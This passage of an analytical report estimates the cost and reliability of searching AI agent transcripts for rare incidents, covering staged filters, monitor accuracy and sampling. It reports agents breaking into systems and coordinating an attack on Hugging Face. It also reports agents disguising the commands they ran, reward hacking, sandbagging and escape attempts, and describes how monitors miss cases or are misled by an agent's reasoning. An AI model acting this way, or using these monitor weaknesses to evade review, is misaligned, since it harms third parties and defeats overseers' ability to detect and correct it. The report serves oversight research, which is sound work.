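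Outside buyers may not pay the list price either. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and an order this large would be a strong candidate. Enough capacity could be harder to get than a discount. Reading 24 trillion tokens in two weeks would require processing about 20 million tokens a second, and Anthropic limits how fast customers can send requests. Anyone who needs more than the highest standard limits has to arrange it with the sales team.

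### How much more a close investigation costs

Reading each transcript once is a very shallow review. The METR and Redwood Research investigation of OpenAI's agents shows what a deeper one can cost. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which they received free. They investigated about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

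Dividing the whole sum by the number of transcripts gives about $300 each. That is an upper limit, because some of the credits paid for the messages and for experiments. At the same rate, 481 million transcripts would cost about $150 billion, roughly 1,500 times the discounted price of reading them all once with Fable 5.2. Transcript length explains part of the difference, but we can't tell how much because OpenAI had some of the quantitative detail about the transcripts redacted.

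The rest comes from the kind of questions that Wijk and colleagues had to answer. A classifier that judges each transcript separately can report that an agent attacked Hugging Face, but it cannot easily show that roughly 700 agents did so together, or who organised them. To work that out, the investigators sorted the messages into categories, reconstructed when agents had sent them and traced assignments from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The formula does not include the cost of such comparisons between transcripts.

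In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent had found a way to make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These substitutions were all small in scale. A classifier that read each transcript once would record the false command as the real one unless it had instructions to look for signs of tampering.

People's time probably cost less than computing. About four weeks passed between the investigators' first visit and publication. Even if all three had worked full-time throughout, at an assumed $2,000 a day each, their time would have cost around $120,000. They had too much text to read themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had to correct their own reading of "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages. They first took it for a stage of a joint project and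 learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

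## How do staged filters cut the cost of a full search?

A staged filter runs a cheap check on every transcript, and a model then carefully reads only the ones the check flags. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a check for signs of internet access left 9.2 million for Claude to read. At 50,000 tokens per transcript and $1 per million tokens, this check cuts the cost of reading from about $24 million to $460,000. But if the check discards a transcript that contains the failure, no later stage will look at it.

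### How the pipeline works

The work starts with a list of existing transcripts, including those in archives, with contractors and in the logs of helper agents. Dubois and colleagues recommend a database that also records details such as the model, task and time, so that people can group and select transcripts. In their own example they dropped incomplete runs, which is sensible for measuring an agent's ability but risky in a search for incidents. The Claude Opus 4.6 run from January ended only when the model used up its token budget, and a database could easily label such a run incomplete.

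Somebody then has to turn the known case into descriptions that a program can apply. A break-in might need two descriptions. For the cheap check, "the transcript contains a public internet address" is enough, but the model that reads the remaining transcripts needs a fuller description, such as "the agent entered a system that its instructions did not cover".

Descriptions of cheating tend to be longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses language models to look for agents that cheat on its tests. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the reviewing model receives the intended solution to the test, a list of known ways to cheat on it, examples of what does and does not count as cheating, and an "other" category. Three models score each transcript, which costs about three times as much as using one, and CAISI counts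 a detection when their average confidence is at least 5 out of 10.

A vague description of the failure can waste the whole search. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent had looked up the answer to a coding task in the project's stored history. The model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the action as cheating only after they gave it a report of the problem.

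Before paying for a full run, a laboratory can try the pipeline on the known cases and a few ordinary transcripts. Dubois and colleagues began with ten transcripts, then added ten more. They noticed that their scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so they changed its instructions. In the full run, the cheap check covers every transcript, a language model reads those that pass, and people review what the model flags.

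### What each stage costs

The average cost per transcript in the corpus is:

c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃

- **c₁** is the cost of running the cheap check on one transcript.
- **c₂** is the cost of having a language model read one.
- **c₃** is the cost of having a person check one.
- **f₁** is the share of all transcripts that the cheap check passes on.
- **f₂** is the share of the transcripts read by the model that it passes to people.

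In Anthropic's search, f₁ was 9.2 million divided by 481 million, or 1.9%. Having the model read a transcript costs 5 cents on the assumptions above, and a ten-minute check by a person at $100 an hour costs $16.67.

The cheap check would cost about $13 in processor time. At four characters per token, the corpus would hold about 96 terabytes of text. A program that searches 100 megabytes a second on one processor core would need about 270 hours, at an assumed 5 cents an hour. Getting the files out of storage would probably cost more.

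| Stage | Transcripts | Cost each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text check | 481 million | Almost nothing | Under $100 |
| Reading by a model | 9.2 million | $0.05 | $460,000 |
| Checking by people, if the model flags 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | $16.67 | $153,000 |
| **Total, without set-up** | | | **$613,000** |

If the model flagged 1 in 100 instead, people would have to check 92,000 transcripts. This would cost $1.5 million, more than three times the cost of the model's reading.

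The estimated cost of having the model read the flagged transcripts is probably too low, because those transcripts are likely longer than average. A long transcript has more chances to contain an internet address, and the known incident runs took between 10 and 34 hours. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post about a tool for searching them, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the flagged transcripts averaged 500,000 tokens, reading them would cost $4.6 million, and the filter would have removed 98% of the transcripts but only 81% of the text.

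A laboratory could save money by showing the model only the passage around each match. Dubois and colleagues suggest that for a specific moment, a few turns before and after can be more useful than the entire transcript. If each reading included 5,000 tokens of context and 2,000 tokens of the agent's instructions, the 9.2 million readings would cost about $64,000. But the model would miss any evidence outside that passage, such as an earlier point where the agent worked out that its target was real.

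An extra stage costs c₁ per transcript and saves c₂ on each transcript it discards, so it pays for itself when it discards more than c₁/c₂ of the transcripts it reads. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much as Claude Fable 5.2, so using it as a filter for the larger model saves money if it discards more than 1.25% of the transcripts. If Haiku read the whole corpus and passed 2% to Fable, the reading would cost about $6.3 million at list price, compared with $192 million for Fable alone.

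Some filters discard too little to cut the cost much. Anthropic ran three of its incident transcripts through the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. All three transcripts triggered the classifiers within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. In a corpus of hacking exercises, a filter like that would send nearly every transcript to the next stage.

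### What each stage loses

The share of true cases that the whole search finds is:

coverage × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the recall of the cheap check, the model and the human reviewers. Coverage is the share of true cases that the search includes, not the share of all transcripts, for the reason given in the earlier example of the forgotten archive.

The share of cases a staged search finds is its coverage multiplied by the recall of each stage. With coverage of 95% and recall of 90%, 90% and 95%, the search finds 73% of the cases. Each stage's recall has to be measured on the cases that reach it. Suppose the text check and the model each miss 10% of cases when tested separately. Together they find 90% if they miss the same disguised cases, but only 80% if they miss entirely different ones.

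It often makes sense to keep the first check loose. In the example above, doubling f₁ to 3.8% would add $460,000 in model reading costs, plus the cost of checking any extra false alarms. That may be worth paying if the looser rule catches cases that the narrow one would discard.

Even after the filter, only one in 1.3 million transcripts was from the seven known incident runs. A model that wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000 would produce about 9,200 false alarms.

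### Choosing the first check

Some first checks use only the text or simple statistics, while others require running a model on every transcript. For example, a model can convert a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Researchers can also record which patterns of activity appear inside a model as it processes the transcript.

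| First check | Cost for 481 million transcripts | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Under $100 of processor time | Addresses, file names, error messages | Different wording, encoded text |
| Run statistics | Similar | Loops, odd scores, unusual use of tools | Harmful runs with an ordinary shape |
| Embeddings | One pass by an embedding model, then little for each new search | Similar acts in different words | One odd act lost in a long passage |
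| Small language model | $2.4 million at list price | Behaviour that people can describe | False alarms, misleading reasoning |
| Internal activity | One or more passes by a model, plus storage | Style, tone, habits of reasoning | Plans that unfold over a long run |

Text patterns suit failures marked by text with a fixed form, such as a public IP address. They are less suited to refusals, which can take almost any wording. The manual for Inspect Scout, a free search tool that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, recommends language-model scanners for nuanced judgements and pattern searches for plain text. One example in the manual searches for leaked secrets using the words "password", "secret" and "token". That search would flag many harmless transcripts, because "token" is also the ordinary word for a unit of text in AI work.

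Internet addresses can cause the same trouble because code and documentation are full of links. A search for any web address would probably flag far more than 1.9% of agents' transcripts. Anthropic presumably used a narrower rule, but its assessment doesn't give the details. A rule can also miss an address that the agent encoded or assembled from pieces in a program.

Run statistics can reveal misbehaviour without using the transcript's wording. Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls*, a talk from a company that sells monitoring software, covers 656 runs of Claude models. On well-defined tasks, the number, order and variety of tool calls were enough to identify misbehaviour with 100% precision. On vague tasks the method failed, and 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until the researchers compared their outputs. Test scores are another readily available signal. Researchers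 found misbehaviour for METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent runs, partly by looking for anomalous scores.

Embeddings can help when nobody knows what wording to expect. In the method that Zhong and colleagues tested, a language model first summarises each action without project-specific details. The software then embeds the summaries and shows a reviewer the kinds of action that are unusually common in one group of runs, such as those of one model. On three sets of agent runs with more than 63,000 actions in total, the reviewer would reach the first confirmed misbehaviour after an average of 1 to 4 actions, compared with 6 to 91 in random order.

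This also led to the discovery that agents in a coding test called Commit0 had been copying the original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers removed that history, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50% to 18.8%.

The method depends on a difference between groups, so a form of cheating that every model used equally often wouldn't stand out. It also isn't a cheap first check for a huge corpus, because a language model has to read every action to summarise it. The embeddings take up space too. Zhong and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers, and at four bytes per number each list needs about 12 kilobytes. If each list represented 1,000 tokens of transcript, the embeddings would take up three times as much space as the text. But a laboratory that stored them could search for a failure discovered next year without paying to process the old transcripts with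 a model again.

The evidence on internal activity comes from an experiment on training rather than a search for rare incidents. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy. They fed stored runs of about 50,000 tokens each to a separate model, Gemma 3, and recorded up to 100 active features per token. The passages overlapped, so Gemma processed most of the text twice. At 100 features per token, even one pass over Anthropic's corpus would produce up to 2.4 quadrillion values.

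The internal features revealed fine details, such as agents adopting a Napoleon persona or correcting themselves in mid-thought. Summaries written by a language model were better at describing strategy and larger failures. Yan and colleagues tested whether each finding helped another model tell early from late training. 26 of the 29 findings based on groups of features did, compared with 3 of the 14 from summaries. Yet the game's developers had rated the summary findings slightly more helpful. A search could use both, but the internal features seem too expensive for a first pass over hundreds of millions of transcripts.

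### From reading a few to checking them all

The UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 transcripts shows that simple counting can reveal a lot once people know what to count. Each of the nine models had attempted each hacking puzzle ten times. The institute wanted to know whether their success rates reflected real ability, or whether refusals and software faults had distorted them.

Researchers first read a selection of failed attempts at ten puzzles. Some models refused outright, some gave up after a while, and some got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers then counted the messages in every transcript. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which they called B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

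B4 had usually typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers. A count of tool calls showed that it used this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had refused to try. The length count had exposed the problem without a language model reading the transcripts.

Keyword searches measured refusals more directly. They found one standard refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. A notice about the provider's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts.

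For less obvious behaviour, such as giving up politely, the researchers had a language model label individual messages in transcripts from ten solved and ten unsolved puzzles. For three models, between 20% and 60% of the messages in the unsolved puzzles said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The researchers assumed these labels were accurate for the post. They said a better study would scan every transcript this way and give the scanner groups of messages together with the tool calls and reasoning.

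The method worked well partly because the problems were common. If 30% of a model's transcripts contain a fault, someone who reads ten at random has a 97% chance of seeing it. Nobody could expect to find a one-in-69-million break-in that way, but after the first one was found, it was possible to switch from reading transcripts to counting cases, as with the common problems.

### Letting an agent choose where to look

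The cost of an agentic search depends on how long the agent works rather than on the size of the corpus. The agent can also follow a clue from one transcript to the next and change its queries based on what it finds, which an exhaustive scan can't do.

Speed probably mattered more than money when Anthropic chose an agentic search in July. Reading all 141,006 transcripts would have cost about $7,000 on the assumptions used here, or $56,000 with Fable 5.2 at its current list price. Even ten times as much would be modest for a company investigating break-ins. Reading the whole list would have removed any doubt about which of its transcripts were covered, but it would have missed the January incident if that transcript was not on the list.

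A laboratory can use an agent to discover the pattern and a simple program to count it. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) tests this approach on a collection of Slovak web pages. The agent has basic details of every document but the text of only about two million documents, or one in 13. It looks for a possible fault, collects evidence for and against it, and writes a rule that selects the affected documents. It then counts the matches and checks the rule's precision. A laboratory could run such a rule on the full text of its agent transcripts, including the parts the agent never opened.

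Docent, which Kapoor and colleagues used to inspect their logs, is a tool from the research organisation Transluce. It has also moved towards a staged filter. Users could describe a behaviour, have a language model search for it and then cluster the results, but Transluce's *Search and clustering* now advises against using this as the main workflow.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the replacement, which starts with a structured query that selects transcripts by their recorded details. A language model then reads each selected transcript, and a further model call can group the answers by cause. If the query returns 100 transcripts, the plan makes 100 reading calls and one grouping call. Users can require their approval before any reading starts, and a repeated step reuses its earlier results if nothing has changed.

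Grouping helps people understand the cases a search has found, but it can't recover anything the query excluded. A single model call can also group only a limited number of answers. At 100 tokens per answer, 9.2 million transcripts would produce 920 million tokens, hundreds of times what current models can read at once. A laboratory would have to group the answers in batches or include only the flagged ones.

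### Failures that one transcript cannot show

Many failures leave obvious text behind. An agent that reaches the internet usually leaves an address, and one that alters a test leaves the edit and the file name. Sometimes the only clue is in the written reasoning. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged the internal research model's break-in because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results.

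Other failures leave no distinctive text. When an agent deliberately does badly on a test, the transcript may look like an honest failure. If a customer asks for the delivery address on file and gets another customer's, the answer can look normal.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, sets out a limit on what any checker can do with one transcript at a time:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the checker flags and the share of clean transcripts that it passes. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two kinds of transcript look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When TV is 0, no reader can do better than chance.

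Xu tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on leaks between customers. All were much weaker than today's best models. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, a 20-line program was right every time, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A cheap program can therefore be more accurate than a model, provided somebody knows what to check.

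For leaks that looked normal, the models needed a second run of the same request in which the other customer's data had changed. They averaged 90% when they had a real second run and a rule for comparing it with the first, and 50.4% when they had to imagine one. The runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost $1.84 each in 2025. At that price, repeating 9.2 million runs for a retrospective review would cost about $17 million. The laboratory would also need working copies of the old test environments.

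Runs are hard to compare because agents rarely use the same words twice. When the models compared only the field the customer asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean answers.

Other patterns appear only across many transcripts. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An attacker can also divide a harmful task among many accounts so that each request looks harmless. A staged filter that judges each transcript separately may discard these requests before anyone compares them.

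*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents read a sample of transcripts and propose patterns. Other agents test each promising pattern on the whole corpus by recording a feature of every transcript and comparing groups, such as successful and failed runs. In one set of answers to difficult academic questions, the system found that 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model, so a text search for error messages would not have found them.

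The reports also helped people fix an agent. Six engineers who received one raised a spreadsheet agent's success rate from 27% to an average of 57%. Another six, with a report from a simpler system, reached 43%.

An analysis of the academic questions cost $71 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $18 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper model. The percentages that Manglik and colleagues give imply a corpus of about 250 transcripts, so the analysis cost about 28 cents or 7 cents per transcript. If the cost grew in proportion to the corpus, the same analysis of 481 million transcripts would cost about $137 million or $35 million. A laboratory could spend less by using an ordinary program to record a few simple features of every transcript, such as the addresses the agent contacted and the accounts it used, and comparing those features before discarding anything.

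## How reliable are classifiers on a failure they were not built for?

In tests on labelled transcripts, the better classifiers find most cases of cheating and wrongly flag a few percent of the clean transcripts. They tend to make more mistakes on long agent transcripts. Anthropic's existing monitor would probably have missed the most worrying of the company's known incidents. In a search for a rare failure, wrongly flagging a few percent of clean transcripts would leave people with hundreds of thousands of harmless transcripts to check.

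### How a prompted classifier works

A prompted classifier is an ordinary language model given written instructions for judging transcripts. The prompt contains a description of the failure, such as "the agent changed a test it had been told to leave alone", followed by the transcript. The model returns a score and usually a reason, and a program flags every transcript whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The model doesn't have to be trained on examples, so a laboratory can have a classifier running within hours of learning about a new failure.

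The monitors that METR tested on MALT, its collection of labelled agent runs, gave scores from 0 to 10. METR split long transcripts into pieces and repeated the transcript's first five messages in each one, so that each piece included the task.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers measure both effects by running the classifier on transcripts whose correct labels they know. They calculate its recall, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean transcripts it flags. They also calculate AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen clean transcript. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

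A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a classifier is good enough for a large search. AUROC summarises performance at every threshold, including loose ones that would flag half the corpus, but a search for a rare failure is practical only at the strictest thresholds.

### Results on labelled transcripts

MALT contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. METR built the dataset because it had no reliable set of cases for testing the monitors it was already using in its evaluations. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task) and 0.91 for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors found 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

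The real figures could easily be lower. MALT has only 103 examples of models cheating in this way without encouragement. METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it produced most of its sandbagging examples by telling a model to underperform, and it warns that these are often obvious. METR says good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

The monitors also missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent told to speed up a program instead tampered with the clock used for scoring, and it said so in a code comment. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A classifier's confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that it took the relevant line into account.

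*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test. It brought together eleven public datasets on reward hacking and ran six models on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets, including part of MALT. Each model received the same instructions and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a transcript showed reward hacking. The table uses a threshold of 50 and omits Grok 4.1 Fast, which its provider withdrew before the test was complete. Accuracy is the share of transcripts that a model labelled correctly.

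| Model | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on agent transcripts | Accuracy on other transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The agent transcripts came from MALT and from TRACE, a set of coding runs with simulated tools. Four of the five models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these transcripts than on the rest, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues can't say why, because the agent transcripts also differ from the rest in length, format, type of cheating and method of labelling.

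The drop might have been larger with longer transcripts. The test excluded 153 transcripts that were over 32,000 tokens. The published counts imply that all of them came from MALT, where they made up more than a quarter of the selection. A typical transcript in the cost estimates above, at 50,000 tokens, would have been too long to include. But today's best models are far stronger than any in the table and would probably do better, at a higher price.

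### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

Accuracy also varied with the kind of cheating. The four stronger models in the table were right at least 98% of the time on transcripts about rewriting the code that calculates the score. On transcripts about interfering with the surrounding test system, they were right only 54% to 72% of the time, although there were at most 43 examples. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a classifier that is accurate on one kind of failure will be accurate on another.

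Training a classifier on examples doesn't reliably improve its performance on new sources. Quan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on five of their six sources, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each source. Training raised the average AUROC on the unseen source from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one source, a set of short tasks with scoring rules that invite cheating.

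Changing the format hurt performance more. After training on free-text transcripts, the model scored 0.997 on new ones from the same sources but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 0.587 it scored before training. A classifier trained to find last year's failure could likewise be worse at finding this year's than the general model it came from. A laboratory also has few examples of a newly discovered failure to train on, so a general model given a description of the new failure seems the better starting point.

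A classifier's score also depends on which parts of a transcript it reads. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.977 on a set of 800 full transcripts. It scored 0.958 when it picked out the most suspicious passages and judged only those, and 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano picked the passages for it. A laboratory that saves money by having a weak model choose the excerpts may lose much of the benefit of having a strong model judge them.

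### Checking only what the classifier flags

Few projects have a labelled collection for the failure they are looking for, and many check only the transcripts that their classifier flags. Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 flagged logs from their agent tests by hand. Precision was 87% for agents breaking instructions on a web-browsing test, 94% for the same failure on a customer-service test, and 100% for agents verifying their own work, a harmless behaviour. They didn't measure recall, because finding a missed case in long, complex transcripts is much harder than recognising a false alarm.

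These figures don't apply to a rare failure. On the web-browsing test, the classifier flagged 67% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones, so most of its flags could be right just because broken instructions were common. If it flagged 60 transcripts out of 100 and 52 of those flags were correct, the eight false alarms came from at most 48 clean transcripts, so it wrongly flagged at least one in six. At that rate, a search of 9.2 million transcripts would produce about 1.5 million false alarms.

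In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a classifier to look for cheating in 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks. The model gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on what the agent's code and commands did rather than what the agent said. It gave 179 runs (13.8%) a score of at least 0.3, which meant that the agent had done something that looked like an attempt to cheat. Of those, 132 (10.2% of all runs) scored at least 0.85, which meant that the finished work contained a deliberate cheat.

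Only 47 runs scored between the two thresholds, because most scores were close to 0 or above 0.85. METR's monitors also tended to give extreme scores. This limits what a laboratory can achieve by adjusting the threshold, because a stricter threshold won't remove false alarms that score as high as the true cases.

The automatic scoring gave no credit to any of the 132 cheats. But if the scoring and the classifier had both missed a cheat, the run would have looked like an honest success. Desai and colleagues say they don't know how many cases they missed and treat 10.2% as a lower bound. They audited each run only once and think later readings could change the rates by several percentage points.

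### When an agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic tested its existing offline monitor on three of its incidents. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after runs finish, and a second stage removes false alarms. The company built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also meant it to catch unusual recklessness. Anthropic also tested the classifier behind auto mode, a feature of its coding product that judges an agent's actions before they take effect.

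| Incident | Offline monitor | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model breaks into a company's application | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm | 7% |

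The monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 claimed that its surroundings were simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor could judge only the instructions, the actions and their results.

Without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model instead, perhaps because nothing else in the transcript clearly showed that anyone was harmed. Auto mode also did badly on this run, which looked much like the ordinary hacking exercises that auto mode was instructed to allow.

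A laboratory could have the classifier read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either reading looked suspicious. For 9.2 million transcripts, the second reading would add at most $460,000 at the prices used earlier, plus the cost of the extra false alarms. There could be many false alarms because agents attack machines in every hacking exercise, including harmless ones. Anthropic's results don't show how often the monitor flags a harmless exercise when it reads the transcript without the reasoning.

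The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks could not separate the attacks from ordinary exercises either, even when Anthropic had them score only the models' actions. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

Other tests had mixed results on whether including the reasoning helps. METR found that hiding it made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code, but made sandbagging harder to detect. Quan and colleagues found that removing it raised the small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950, and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged.

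Anthropic's percentages also apply to individual actions, whereas a search has to classify whole transcripts. The Opus 4.7 run described earlier had 2,074 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a harmless run of that length would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag. A laboratory therefore can't have a person review every transcript with at least one flagged action. But if it requires several flags, it may discard a run with only one clearly harmful action.

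AI agents that investigate a case at length have similar weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents analysing the Hugging Face attack often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project, with an innocent-looking description. The agent analysing the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the action.

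The analysts made simpler mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Better instructions helped somewhat. Transcripts can be inaccurate, so investigators also need independent records, such as network logs.

### What false alarms cost

In the large search, 9.2 million transcripts are left after the first filter, so a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 9,200 of them. If ten of the transcripts are true cases and the classifier finds them all, only about one flag in 920 will be right.

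The table shows how the cost of checking depends on the false-alarm rate, again assuming ten minutes per transcript at $100 an hour. A working year is 1,800 hours.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Cost of checking | Working years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 920 | $15,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | $153,000 | 0.9 |
| 2.2% (the lowest in *RH-Detect*) | 202,000 | $3.4 million | 19 |
| 5% (the rate METR could manage) | 460,000 | $7.7 million | 43 |
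| 35.3% (the highest in *RH-Detect*) | 3.2 million | $54 million | 301 |

METR could manage a false-alarm rate of 5% because its evaluations are small. At that rate, 1,000 clean runs would produce 50 false alarms. In the large search, the staff time needed at the same rate would cost almost 17 times as much as having the model read the transcripts.

Some flags will need more than a ten-minute check, and a full reading of a 50,000-token transcript costs $250. If one in ten of the 9,200 false alarms needed a full reading, those 920 readings would cost $230,000, more than all the short checks combined.

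A stronger model could read the flagged transcripts before people do. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, reading 9,200 of them would cost about $3,700. If the model correctly dismissed nine false alarms in ten, it would save almost $140,000 in short human checks. But it might also dismiss some true cases, particularly if the same persuasive reasoning misled both models.

Labelled collections are generally too small to show whether a classifier's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. MALT has 1,014 manually checked clean runs. A classifier with that rate would wrongly flag about one of them, but by chance it might flag none or three. In the large search, a rate of 0.3% instead of 0.1% would add more than 18,000 false alarms.

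False-alarm rates can be much lower for some failures. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic reviewed the contractor chats that had run without biology filters, Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The review covered 133 million exchanges, so even if every flag was wrong, there were only nine false alarms per million exchanges, less than a hundredth of the 0.1% rate. But a dangerous biology question is usually visible in a single message, whereas a break-in may become clear only after hundreds of actions. The low number of flags also doesn't show how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

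### Mistakes by reviewers, and what counts as an incident

Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training environments that reward cheating or are broken, and people decide what to do about each flag. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

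Faults in those environments were common. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix. If only one flag in 920 is correct, as in the example above, reviewers have even more reason to expect a false alarm. A reviewer who dismissed every flagged transcript without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every real case. A laboratory can check for missed cases by mixing known ones into the flagged transcripts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

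The definition of an incident can affect the total as much as the classifier's accuracy does. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to bypass a monitor or escape a test environment. The total covered internal testing and real-world use, and it included failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm.

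The total is therefore not a count of break-ins, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding of only four incidents of the most serious kind. Laboratories run so many tests that totals easily become large. In an experiment Mills cites, Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete the task without escaping its test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

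## When is a sample of transcripts enough?

A sample is enough when a laboratory wants to know how common a behaviour is, but not when it wants to find every serious case. Reading 100,000 random transcripts would give a good estimate of the rate of a fault that affects 1% of runs. But the corpus held 481 million transcripts, so the same sample would almost certainly contain none of the seven runs from Anthropic's four known incidents.

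### Why random samples miss rare incidents

If a laboratory reads a randomly chosen share s of its transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one of k cases is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With seven cases in the corpus, a 1% sample has a 7% chance of containing at least one. Reading those 4.8 million transcripts would cost about $240,000 at the 5 cents each assumed earlier. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, you would have to read 35% of the corpus, which would cost $8.4 million. At the same assumed price, the staged filter needed only $460,000 of reading by a model and found all four incidents.

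A sample large enough to include one case will probably still miss others. Three of the four incidents consisted of a single run, so a 35% sample would on average include fewer than two of the four. For a 95% chance of including all seven runs, the laboratory would have to read 99.3% of the corpus. Anthropic's routine reviews, which checked a sample of its evaluation transcripts, were therefore unlikely to catch something this rare.

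### How well a sample measures a rate

The accuracy of an estimated rate depends mainly on how many cases of the failure the sample contains. With k cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the estimate, which is 20% for 100 cases and 10% for 400. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so a sample of 100,000 transcripts measures a rate about as well in a corpus of 481 million as in one of 10 million.

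| True prevalence | Cases expected in a sample of 100,000 | Likely result |
|---|---:|---|
| 2.5% | 2,500 | An estimate between 2.4% and 2.6% |
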